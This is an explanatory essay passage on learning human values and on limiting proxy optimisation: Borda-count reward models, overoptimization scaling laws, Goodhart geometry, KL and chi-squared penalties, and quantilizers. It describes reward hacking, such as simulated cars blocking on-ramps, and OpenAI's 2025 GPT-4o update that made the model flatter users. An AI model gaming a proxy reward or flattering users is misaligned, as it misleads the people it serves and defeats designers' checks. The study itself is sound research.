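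Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. A program would then give more weight to a decision someone thought about for a week than to one they made in a second. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, which treats biases as sensible in the environment where humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely hard to carry out, and that it wrongly assumes people share evolution's goals. The second objection seems weaker against Zhi-Xuan's version, which only has to explain why people make mistakes, not where their goals came from. But this version still won't settle cases like Allais's, where people disagree about whether there was a mistake.

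### A function fitted to several people

Suppose two people share a house. One wants it at 18 degrees and the other at 26, and each scores a temperature t by minus the square of its distance from their favourite. The average of their scores is

−½(t − 18)² − ½(t − 26)² = −(t − 22)² − 16

A program that fits one function to both sets of scores by least squares will learn this average and set the thermostat to 22, which neither person wants. That may be a decent compromise if both can put up with being four degrees off, but not if neither can sleep at 22 and they could have heated their bedrooms separately.

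Reward models usually learn from comparisons instead of scores, which gives a different result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn at random, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a mixed group ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an option wins. If both people always choose the temperature nearer to their favourite, the shares depend on which temperatures the designer asks about.

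| Temperatures compared | 18 wins | 22 wins | 26 wins | Program sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18, 22, 26 | 50% | 50% | 50% | Any of the three |
| 18, 22, 26, 29 | 50% | 50% | 67% | 26 |
| 15, 18, 22, 26 | 67% | 50% | 50% | 18 |
| 15, 18, 22, 26, 29 | 63% | 50% | 63% | 18 or 26 |

Neither person likes 29 best, but adding it to the list makes 26 the winner, because both people prefer 26 to 29 and only one of them prefers 18 or 22 to 29. The compromise of 22 doesn't win outright with or without 29 on the list.

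People can also gain by lying. With 29 on the list, the person who wants 18 degrees could claim to like 22 best, then 18, then 29, and 26 least. The program would then choose 22 instead of 26. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the people who rate a chatbot's answers have the same incentive.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20% gain 10. Including it would raise average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% of users would prefer an answer without it. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, including it would lower average utility by 0.4 units, yet users'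 comparisons would be the same. The researchers prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has.

This isn't always a drawback. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which protects the majority from a small group that feels very strongly. It also ranks options the same way as average utility when people's disagreements amount to the same random noise on every option.

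Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the problem on a well-known set of comparisons between chatbot responses. Raters had judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but the reward model's training data didn't show which standard applied to each pair. The researchers measured how often the model scored an unsafe response above a safe one when a prompt had tried to trick the chatbot. A model trained on the helpfulness half did so 52% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness half 4%, and one trained on both 25%. They also trained models that gave each response a range of scores, which was wide where the two standards conflicted. Judging responses by the bottom of their range cut the rate to 13% for the better version. That version matched raters' helpfulness judgments 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary combined model. Designers can thus use the range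 to find disagreements that a single score hides, though someone still has to decide what to do about them.

Even data from one person can produce a function that doesn't match their values. If a traveller values an hour at $60 on business trips and $10 on holidays, and the program isn't told which trip is which, it will learn a value somewhere in between, which is wrong for both kinds of trip.

Economists have an argument for deliberately pooling people's utilities. John Harsanyi proved that if every person and the program satisfy the axioms of expected utility, all of them share the same beliefs, and the program prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the program must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and it assumes individual utility functions that people may not have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that raters usually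 judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, and are seldom asked what would be best for themselves. Adding up such judgements doesn't measure anyone's welfare, and it may make more sense to give extra weight to the people a harmful answer would affect, or to give some people a veto. For example, writers might be allowed to veto a chatbot that copies their stories, even if most users would enjoy it.

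### Values about things that may not exist

A program that learned one person's preferences perfectly would still have to work out what those preferences are about. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people's values concern things in their own picture of the world, such as trees, friends and other people's happiness. People infer these things from what they see and hear, and they can be wrong about them. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what a program should do for this person.

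Suppose a traveller pays extra for a carbon offset, believing that it cancels out the flight's emissions, but the offset does nothing. A program that learns from the purchase might infer that the traveller likes offsets and keep buying them. If it instead inferred that the traveller wants lower emissions, it might suggest the train.

Asking people directly can make things worse. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the pictures. Some of the worlds contain a genocide somewhere remote. The person doesn't notice it in most of the pictures, but ranks a world low when its picture includes a news broadcast showing the graves, so the AI learns that they prefer genocides that stay out of the news. Having people rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve this, because they can't predict all the consequences, and some actions may not fit their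 picture of the world, just as a premodern thinker could hardly have had a view on genetic engineering.

The program's predictions may be wrong if it uses the person's model of the world, but a better model may not include some of the things the person cares about. Wentworth considers this dilemma the main conceptual obstacle to AI alignment.

That may be true for an AI that rearranges the world, but a flight agent and a traveller mean the same thing by an arrival time. Wentworth accepts that many human concepts correspond to real patterns. Even an alien, for example, could notice that examining one tree tells you something about other trees.

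Behaviour reveals especially little about how much a person values things that their choices don't affect. Most people hope that strangers on other continents are happy, but hardly anything they do shows how strongly. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting such values from a small sample of behaviour the value generalization problem.

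### Preferences that people make up or change

People asked what an hour of travel is worth often seem to work out an answer on the spot rather than report one they already had. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A traveller might likewise say that an hour is worth $40 just after looking at a $2,000 fare and $20 after looking at a $200 one, and there would be no more reason to treat one answer as true than the other.

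According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people make a decision by evaluating the options in several separate ways, weighing those evaluations against each other if they can, and then choosing. A utility function records the result of the weighing but not the reasons for it. Someone who picks a slow train for the view will want a different train at night, but a program that has learned only that they like slow trains will still pick the slow one.

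Preferences also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that language models optimise a snapshot of preferences taken when developers collected the data, while users and the world keep changing. Updating the snapshot is enough if the person has only learned something. For example, a traveller who tries a sleeper train and hates it now knows more about their own tastes, and the program can aim at what they would want with full information.

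Choosing between an old preference and a new one is harder when neither is better informed. Someone may value adventure at 25 and quiet at 60. A program planning their whole life would have to decide how much weight to give each age, just as it would have to weigh the preferences of two people sharing a thermostat. If the program serves only the current preferences, it can score well by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that someone would have to say which changes are legitimate, and that it isn't obvious how to do this.

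### Assembling a utility function from fragments

If a person has no utility function to discover, perhaps a program could build an acceptable one. Stuart Armstrong, who had helped prove that behaviour doesn't determine values, proposed this in a research agenda. The Future of Life Institute (2019) summarises the agenda as a way to turn a person's preferences into an "adequate" utility function.

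Armstrong starts with *partial preferences*, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. They exist in the person's mental model of the world, not just in their behaviour. Treating these comparisons as the person's preferences is a normative assumption, which gets around the impossibility result. The program would collect partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that disturb the person's thinking as little as possible. It would weight each preference by how strongly the person holds it, extend it to new situations and add them all up. It would then adjust the weights to reflect the person's preferences about their own preferences.

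Suppose a traveller's wish to arrive rested has a weight of 3 and their wish to save $200 has a weight of 2. The program would buy the more comfortable ticket. But if the traveller also wants to be someone who doesn't fuss about comfort, the program might halve the weight on arriving rested to 1.5 and buy the cheaper ticket.

The process can produce a utility function even when a person's preferences contradict each other. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* gives the example of someone who thinks that Australia's coastal cities get nicer as you go clockwise, which can't be true all the way round. If each step clockwise is supposed to add the same amount, the best least-squares fit gives every city the same score. That seems sensible, but the person would reject it for every pair of neighbouring cities.

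The program also doesn't have to force people to be rational. In *Toy model #6*, rationality overrides other preferences only if the person gives it great weight, since people don't always change their views when they can't find the flaw in an argument. Someone who sees the proof that their choices in Allais's problem are inconsistent, but still wants to make both, could keep some of that preference.

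*Fake Utility Functions* argues that many human values, such as parents' love for their children, aren't derived from some other value, so the finished function would have to be long. A bigger difficulty is that Armstrong's procedure involves many arbitrary choices, such as how to put different preferences on a common scale. He hopes that all the reasonable options would avoid disasters, in which case it may not matter that they produce different functions. But a powerful search tends to find the outcomes on which two slightly different functions disagree, so this hope needs more support than his agenda gives it.

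### What the person would want if they knew more

Another approach is to aim at what people would want after correcting their mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it's in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

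Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act only where these wishes agreed. This could resolve some of the difficulties above. The traveller who learns that the carbon offset does nothing will probably stop wanting it, and some people do change their answers in Allais's problem after hearing the arguments.

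Yudkowsky names three ways the extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* means it could produce many different results. *Muddle* means the person contradicts themselves, like someone who wouldn't want a banana if they had one and would complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Buying a slightly more expensive ticket to avoid a two-day layover involves a very short distance, because the traveller would agree as soon as they saw the itinerary. At a long distance, the person's present self couldn't understand the result.

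Yudkowsky recommends caution for all three. The AI should need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it, and if the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, it should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. He adds that people helping a friend should never extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree with, because people are bad at extrapolating and too inclined to interfere.

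The idea is clearest when the person lacks a fact, as Fred does. It gives much less guidance about ambitious projects, because the result may depend on what the person learns first or which arguments they hear. Someone has to choose the process of reflection, and that choice reintroduces normative assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how to put the idea into practice.

### Harm without a true utility function

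Even without a true utility function V, optimising a proxy can make things worse by a weaker standard. Neth's conditions for proxy failure require only a ranking of outcomes, which may be incomplete, or just a best outcome.

Someone who makes Allais's choices still prefers $4,000 to $3,000 and $3,000 to nothing, so a program that spends all their savings makes them worse off by their own ranking of outcomes. The two people who disagree about the thermostat both prefer 22 degrees to 40, so a program that heats the house to 40 has failed them both, even though no single utility function represents them. A person whose preferences change between the ages of 25 and 60 would probably hate a two-day layover at either age.

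The weaker standard has limits. If people can't compare the starting point with the outcome the program reaches, Neth's argument is inconclusive. The designer also still has to find out what the ranking is, so the weaker standard doesn't help with the problem of inferring values from behaviour.

Making the program's own preferences consistent doesn't make them match a person's values either. Decision theorists have proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as though it maximises some utility function. Neth objects that this doesn't limit which outcomes have high utility, so an AI could satisfy every axiom and still kill everyone.

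### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude, more radically, that AI systems shouldn't aim at people's preferences in the first place. They think an AI should follow standards suited to its role and agreed on by the people it affects. A general-purpose assistant would try to be a good assistant. It would learn its user's preferences as part of the job, but it wouldn't claim to know the best option when the user faced a hard choice, manipulate the user into wanting something else, or harm other people on request.

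They argue that developers already do something like this without saying so. A rater who marks one answer as more helpful than another is applying a standard of helpfulness, not reporting which answer would make their own life better. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also discusses this argument.

The proposal deals well with some of the difficulties. A program that maximises satisfied preferences may have a reason to simplify its user's tastes, whereas a good assistant has a reason not to. People with very different values can also agree more easily on what an assistant should do than on what the world should be like, much as they agree that a travel agent shouldn't secretly take commissions. But they will still disagree about some things, such as when an assistant should refuse a request. Someone has to decide this, and a user who disagrees with the decision may reasonably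 feel that the assistant isn't theirs.

It also doesn't remove the need for a proxy. A reward model that scores answers as good or bad assistance will still make mistakes that a hard search can find.

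## How much optimisation a rough function can bear

A reward model's mistakes do little harm until optimisation is strong enough to find them, so it helps to know how strong that is. Measuring this with real people would be very expensive, because they would have to rate a huge number of answers at every level of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as true utility. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

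Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that it writes higher-scoring answers. They measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence of the new answers from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, this is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, where log is the natural logarithm and a nat is about 1.44 bits. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers comes to 5.9 nats.

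One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. So the gold score is an imperfect measure too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

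### Where the curves peak

Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the results well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score is

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α mostly determines the early gains and β how quickly they fade.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance at which the score peaks, as the maximum score.) The score returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence.

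The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β log d − β, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is βd. The score falls back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

The table uses the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n.

| Answers compared | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
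| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 0.50 |

With best-of-n, the first ten answers provide nearly three-quarters of the possible gain, and comparing about forty times the optimal number loses only 7% of it. The loss is small because each extra nat of optimisation requires almost three times as many answers.

Optimising too far does more harm with reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. According to the formula, a run twice as long as the best one would lose 39% of the gain, and one 2.7 times as long would lose all of it.

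Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to old data. KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence for the same improvement, presumably because training also changes the answers in ways that affect neither score.

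Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could bear more optimisation. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold model's.

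Collecting fresh comparisons as the language model changes should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that if α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final score. Four rounds that together cover the best distance for a single round would then achieve 2.4 times the gain of that single round. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and the formula can't hold for very large k.

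### What more data buys

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but found no clean law for how much. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192.

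The peak gain grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The same pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit to log M worked almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

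They also have a theory that predicts this. In a simple model where the answers' true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence the program is allowed and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the program knows nothing about the rest. It can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

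This suggests a rule for how hard to search, which is to let K grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so someone with ten times as many comparisons should consider at most about ten times as many answers. The rule doesn't give the starting point, though. Aouad and colleagues found each peak from the gold scores, which a developer with real users doesn't have. They also haven't tested the law on human preferences.

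The results make it doubtful that anyone could fit a reward model to a single person from scratch. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. Participants in the heart transplant study answered only about forty questions each, which was enough because their functions had just six weights. A personal reward model would have to be trained mostly on other people's comparisons, which brings back the problem of fitting one function to people who disagree.

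### A rollback in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. By its own account, it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and in small trials users seemed to like the new model. The company released it even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

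This is a real case in which a proxy rose while quality fell, and the usual tests didn't detect this. It doesn't show where on a curve the model was, because OpenAI had changed the proxy and several other things at once. Less training might have produced milder flattery, but a thumbs-up from someone who enjoys being flattered is misleading however much the model is optimised for it.

### Why true reward turns down

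Language models are too complicated for researchers to work out exactly why the true score starts to fall, so *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* used small artificial worlds where everything can be calculated, such as grids that an agent walks across. The researchers drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make better and worse proxies. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, true reward fell as optimisation increased. That figure includes tiny drops and depends on which worlds and rewards they sampled, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is in real systems.

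Their explanation is geometric. If we describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces. Average reward rises steadily in one direction across this shape, and the true reward and the proxy rise in somewhat different directions.

In a two-dimensional version, an assistant can spend up to 100 hours on two jobs. An hour on the first is worth 1 to the principal and an hour on the second is worth 1.2, but the proxy swaps the two values. The assistant starts with 10 hours on each and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

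| Stage | First job (hours) | Second job (hours) | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10 | 10 | 22 | 22 |
| All 100 hours in use | 53.6 | 46.4 | 110.7 | 109.3 |
| Proxy maximised | 100 | 0 | 120 | 100 |

While the assistant has hours to spare, it does more of both jobs, and both the proxy score and the principal's true reward rise. Once the hours run out, it can do more of one job only by doing less of the other, and every such trade that raises the proxy lowers the true reward. The directions that most increase the proxy and the true reward are only about 10 degrees apart, so the true reward can fall even when the proxy is good, although a fall becomes less likely as the angle shrinks. When the set of possible choices is a shape with many faces, the optimisation path keeps hitting new ones, and the true reward might start to fall at each turn.

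### Stopping early

The same paper derives a rule for when to stop optimising. The designer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The program stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its value before the path hit any face.

In the example, the gain per unit of distance drops to 9% of its earlier value when the hours run out. The sine of the true angle is 0.18, so a designer who knew the angle would set the threshold at 18% and stop there, with a true utility of 109.3. A designer who wrongly thought the angle was at most 5 degrees would set it at 8.7% and keep optimising to the end. If the proxy had been exactly right, a designer who allowed for 10 degrees of error would have given up 9.3 of a possible 120 in utility unnecessarily.

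The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. That seems a large loss, given that four-fifths of the experiments had no fall to prevent. The researchers recommend the rule mainly when avoiding a fall is essential. The designer would also need a reliable limit on the angle, and would have to get it from the accuracy of the learned proxy or from expert judgements of true reward.

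### KL penalties

Developers of language models more often use a *KL penalty*. Training then maximises the average proxy score minus some multiple of the KL divergence from the original model, so a change to the answers helps only if it raises the score by more than it raises the penalty. Maximising this exactly would produce the Boltzmann optimiser from the railway example, with a heavier penalty giving a smaller k.

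In that example, the proxy gave the highest score to a crash, and all four switch settings started out equally likely. A real signalman hardly ever causes a crash. Suppose he sends both trains straight 40% of the time, turns train 2 alone 30% of the time, turns train 1 alone 29.9% of the time, and causes a crash 0.1% of the time.

| Pressure (k) | Chance of a crash | Expected true utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
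| 0 | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| 15 | 1.1% | 0.88 |
| 40 | 12% | 0.79 |
| 60 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.02 |

With a moderate penalty, the program does nearly as well as the best setting, which is worth 0.9, even though its proxy is wrong about the worst setting. With a weak penalty, it does worse than the signalman. But the designer can't tell where to stop without the last column, which they don't have.

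Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, with or without a penalty. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

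KL penalties also work poorly when proxy scores are heavy-tailed, because they penalise rare, enormous scores very little. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. A program could behave normally 99.9% of the time and otherwise choose an outcome that scores over a million. This raises the average proxy score by about 1,000 and adds only 0.03 nats of KL divergence, while true utility may hardly change. In their paper on catastrophic Goodhart, Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a program can raise their average by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small.

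### The Goldilocks theorem

Marklund and colleagues showed that a safe proxy might need an enormous number of bits, but they also proved a more hopeful result about weak optimisation, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The baseline is the best true utility a designer can expect from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or people's values. Several policies may tie for best, and the program starts by picking one of them at random. It then moves away from that random choice to raise its proxy score, subject to a KL penalty.

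The theorem is that, however few bits of information about people's values a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure give higher expected true utility than the baseline. The only condition is that the tied policies sometimes turn out to differ in true utility, since otherwise choosing between them would gain nothing.

The Boltzmann optimiser shows why this is plausible. As k rises from zero, expected true utility at first changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V under the base distribution. So if that covariance is even slightly positive, the proxy does some good as long as the program optimises it weakly enough. In the railway example, the covariance is positive under the signalman's probabilities, but it was slightly negative when all four settings were equally likely, so even the weakest optimisation did harm in that case.

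The theorem doesn't establish how much optimisation pressure is right or how large the gain will be, and the gain could be tiny. It proves only that a suitable proxy exists, so a proxy that someone has already built may not be suitable. Marklund and colleagues also point out that limiting a program's capabilities limits the value it can produce.

### A penalty for correlated proxies

People usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in ordinary circumstances. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise this by defining a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward under some *base policy*, such as ordinary human behaviour. *Reward hacking* occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

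One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars try to improve the flow of traffic. The proxy is average speed, and among human drivers higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the self-driving cars that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

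rise in V ≥ (rise in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The *χ² divergence* (chi-squared) is another measure of how far the new distribution is from the base. It is the average, under the base distribution, of (r − 1)², where r is an outcome's new probability divided by its base probability.

The proof is short:

1. Because the correlation is r, one can write U as rV + √(1 − r²)W, where W is uncorrelated with V and has a standard deviation of 1.
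2. Moving to the new distribution can change the average of W by at most √χ². This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
3. So the rise in U is at most r times the rise in V, plus √((1 − r²) × χ²). Rearranging gives the limit.

One example of what this guarantees uses a proxy with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, and a program that picks at random from the top-scoring part of the base distribution.

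| Share it picks from | Rise in proxy | Deduction for χ² | Guaranteed rise in true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 1.90 | 0.18 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 4.34 | None |

The guarantee is best at around the top 20% and disappears at around the top 4%. The actual result may be much better. If the proxy's errors are normal and independent of true reward, the top 1% would bring a rise of 2.4. The guarantee is much weaker because it has to hold for every pattern of errors with that correlation.

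Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². This can't guarantee an improvement, because there may be no policy that makes the right-hand side of the inequality positive. In that case, the program can avoid a loss by staying with the base policy.

### Penalising states as well as actions

A standard KL penalty compares the actions that the two policies would take in each situation. The new penalty from Laidlaw and colleagues compares the policies' *occupancy measures*, which also include how often each policy gets into each situation. In their simulation of a diabetic patient, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time took very similar actions to the base policy, but the small differences added up, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

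They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
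| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the result was much worse than the base policy every time. The χ² penalty did better than the KL penalty in all five environments, but the size of its benefit varied. For glucose, it closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, while the KL penalty closed none of it. For the pandemic, the χ² penalty closed only 11%. The two penalties were nearly tied for the chatbot, which is less surprising because the chatbot gives a single reply that doesn't lead to later situations. The choice of penalty should matter more for agents that take many steps.

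However, these figures are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers picked using the true reward. The strength recommended in the theory depends on r, but someone has to estimate r, and an estimate based on ordinary behaviour can miss rare, extreme errors. Occupancy is also harder to measure than actions. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second neural network to estimate it, so their program optimised only an approximation of the penalty in the theorem.

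### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a simpler limit in 2015. Her abstract, quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program designed to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A *quantilizer* picks an action at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, instead of taking the action with the highest score. With q = 0.01 and a thousand equally likely tickets, it would pick one of the ten cheapest at random.

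The main result about quantilizers is easy to prove:

1. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q.
2. The quantilizer keeps their relative probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. An action with base probability p therefore gets p/q if it is in the top fraction and 0 if it isn't.
3. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Adding up over all the harmful actions, the risk of harm is at most the base risk divided by q.

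If ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and q = 0.01, the risk is at most one in ten thousand. By the same argument, the average harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, as long as harm is never negative.

The proof doesn't depend on the proxy, so the limit holds even if the proxy scores the disaster highest. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An outcome can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, so its probability rises by at most a factor of n.

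Limits on KL or χ² divergence protect much less against rare disasters. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a χ² divergence of 99 from the base distribution. The table shows how likely a one-in-a-million disaster could become under each kind of limit.

| Limit | Highest possible chance of the disaster |
| --- | --- |
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% |
| χ² divergence of 99 | 1% |
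| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 0.01% |

These are worst cases, and a program would reach them only if its proxy gave the disaster a high enough score. But they matter when nobody has checked the proxy's scores for disasters.

Quantilizers also make ordinary testing more useful. A test on random options can't rule out serious errors, but it can show that they are rare, which is enough to limit a quantilizer's chance of acting on one. If a designer checks 10,000 random options and finds no serious error, the error rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that draws from the same distribution then has at most about a 0.3% chance of choosing an option with a serious error. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* mentions quantilizers as the kind of design its results favour.

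*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea in a small grid. Up to four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9, and one faulty square appeared to give 1 but gave nothing. Ordinary learning agents couldn't overcome the false signal, but quantilising helped. The grid suited the method because the good squares scored nearly as high as the faulty one and could outnumber it.

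### The price of a safe limit

A quantilizer gives up some performance, but often not much. In the earlier hotel example with normal errors, choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 hotels brought a true gain of 4.6, while drawing at random from the top 1% would have brought 3.8. Making q ten times smaller would raise the average score of the chosen hotel by about a quarter but make the limit on risk ten times weaker, which is rarely worthwhile if the possible harm is serious.

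The loss is much larger when the best action is rare. The limit applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a brilliant plan, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The quantilizer could probably write a better-than-average email, but it would be very unlikely to find a cure for a disease that no one has been able to cure.

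All of these methods except early stopping also depend on a safe base distribution. If 0.1% of itineraries have a terrible layover and those are the cheapest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will buy one of them 10% of the time. If 1% do, it will buy one every time. People's past behaviour is a safer base than random actions, provided the people were careful and the situation hasn't changed. A language model trained to imitate people could also supply the base, but it may do dangerous things more often than they did.

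Heavy tails cause a different problem for quantilizers than for KL penalties. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of scores, so an extreme score has no more influence than any other score in the top fraction. But the limit on average harm is useful only if the average was small to start with. When the possible harms are heavy-tailed, a few very rare disasters can account for most of the expected harm, and the designer may then have no idea what the average is. A smaller q can also give a worse result. When the hotels' errors were heavy-tailed, the best q was about a half.

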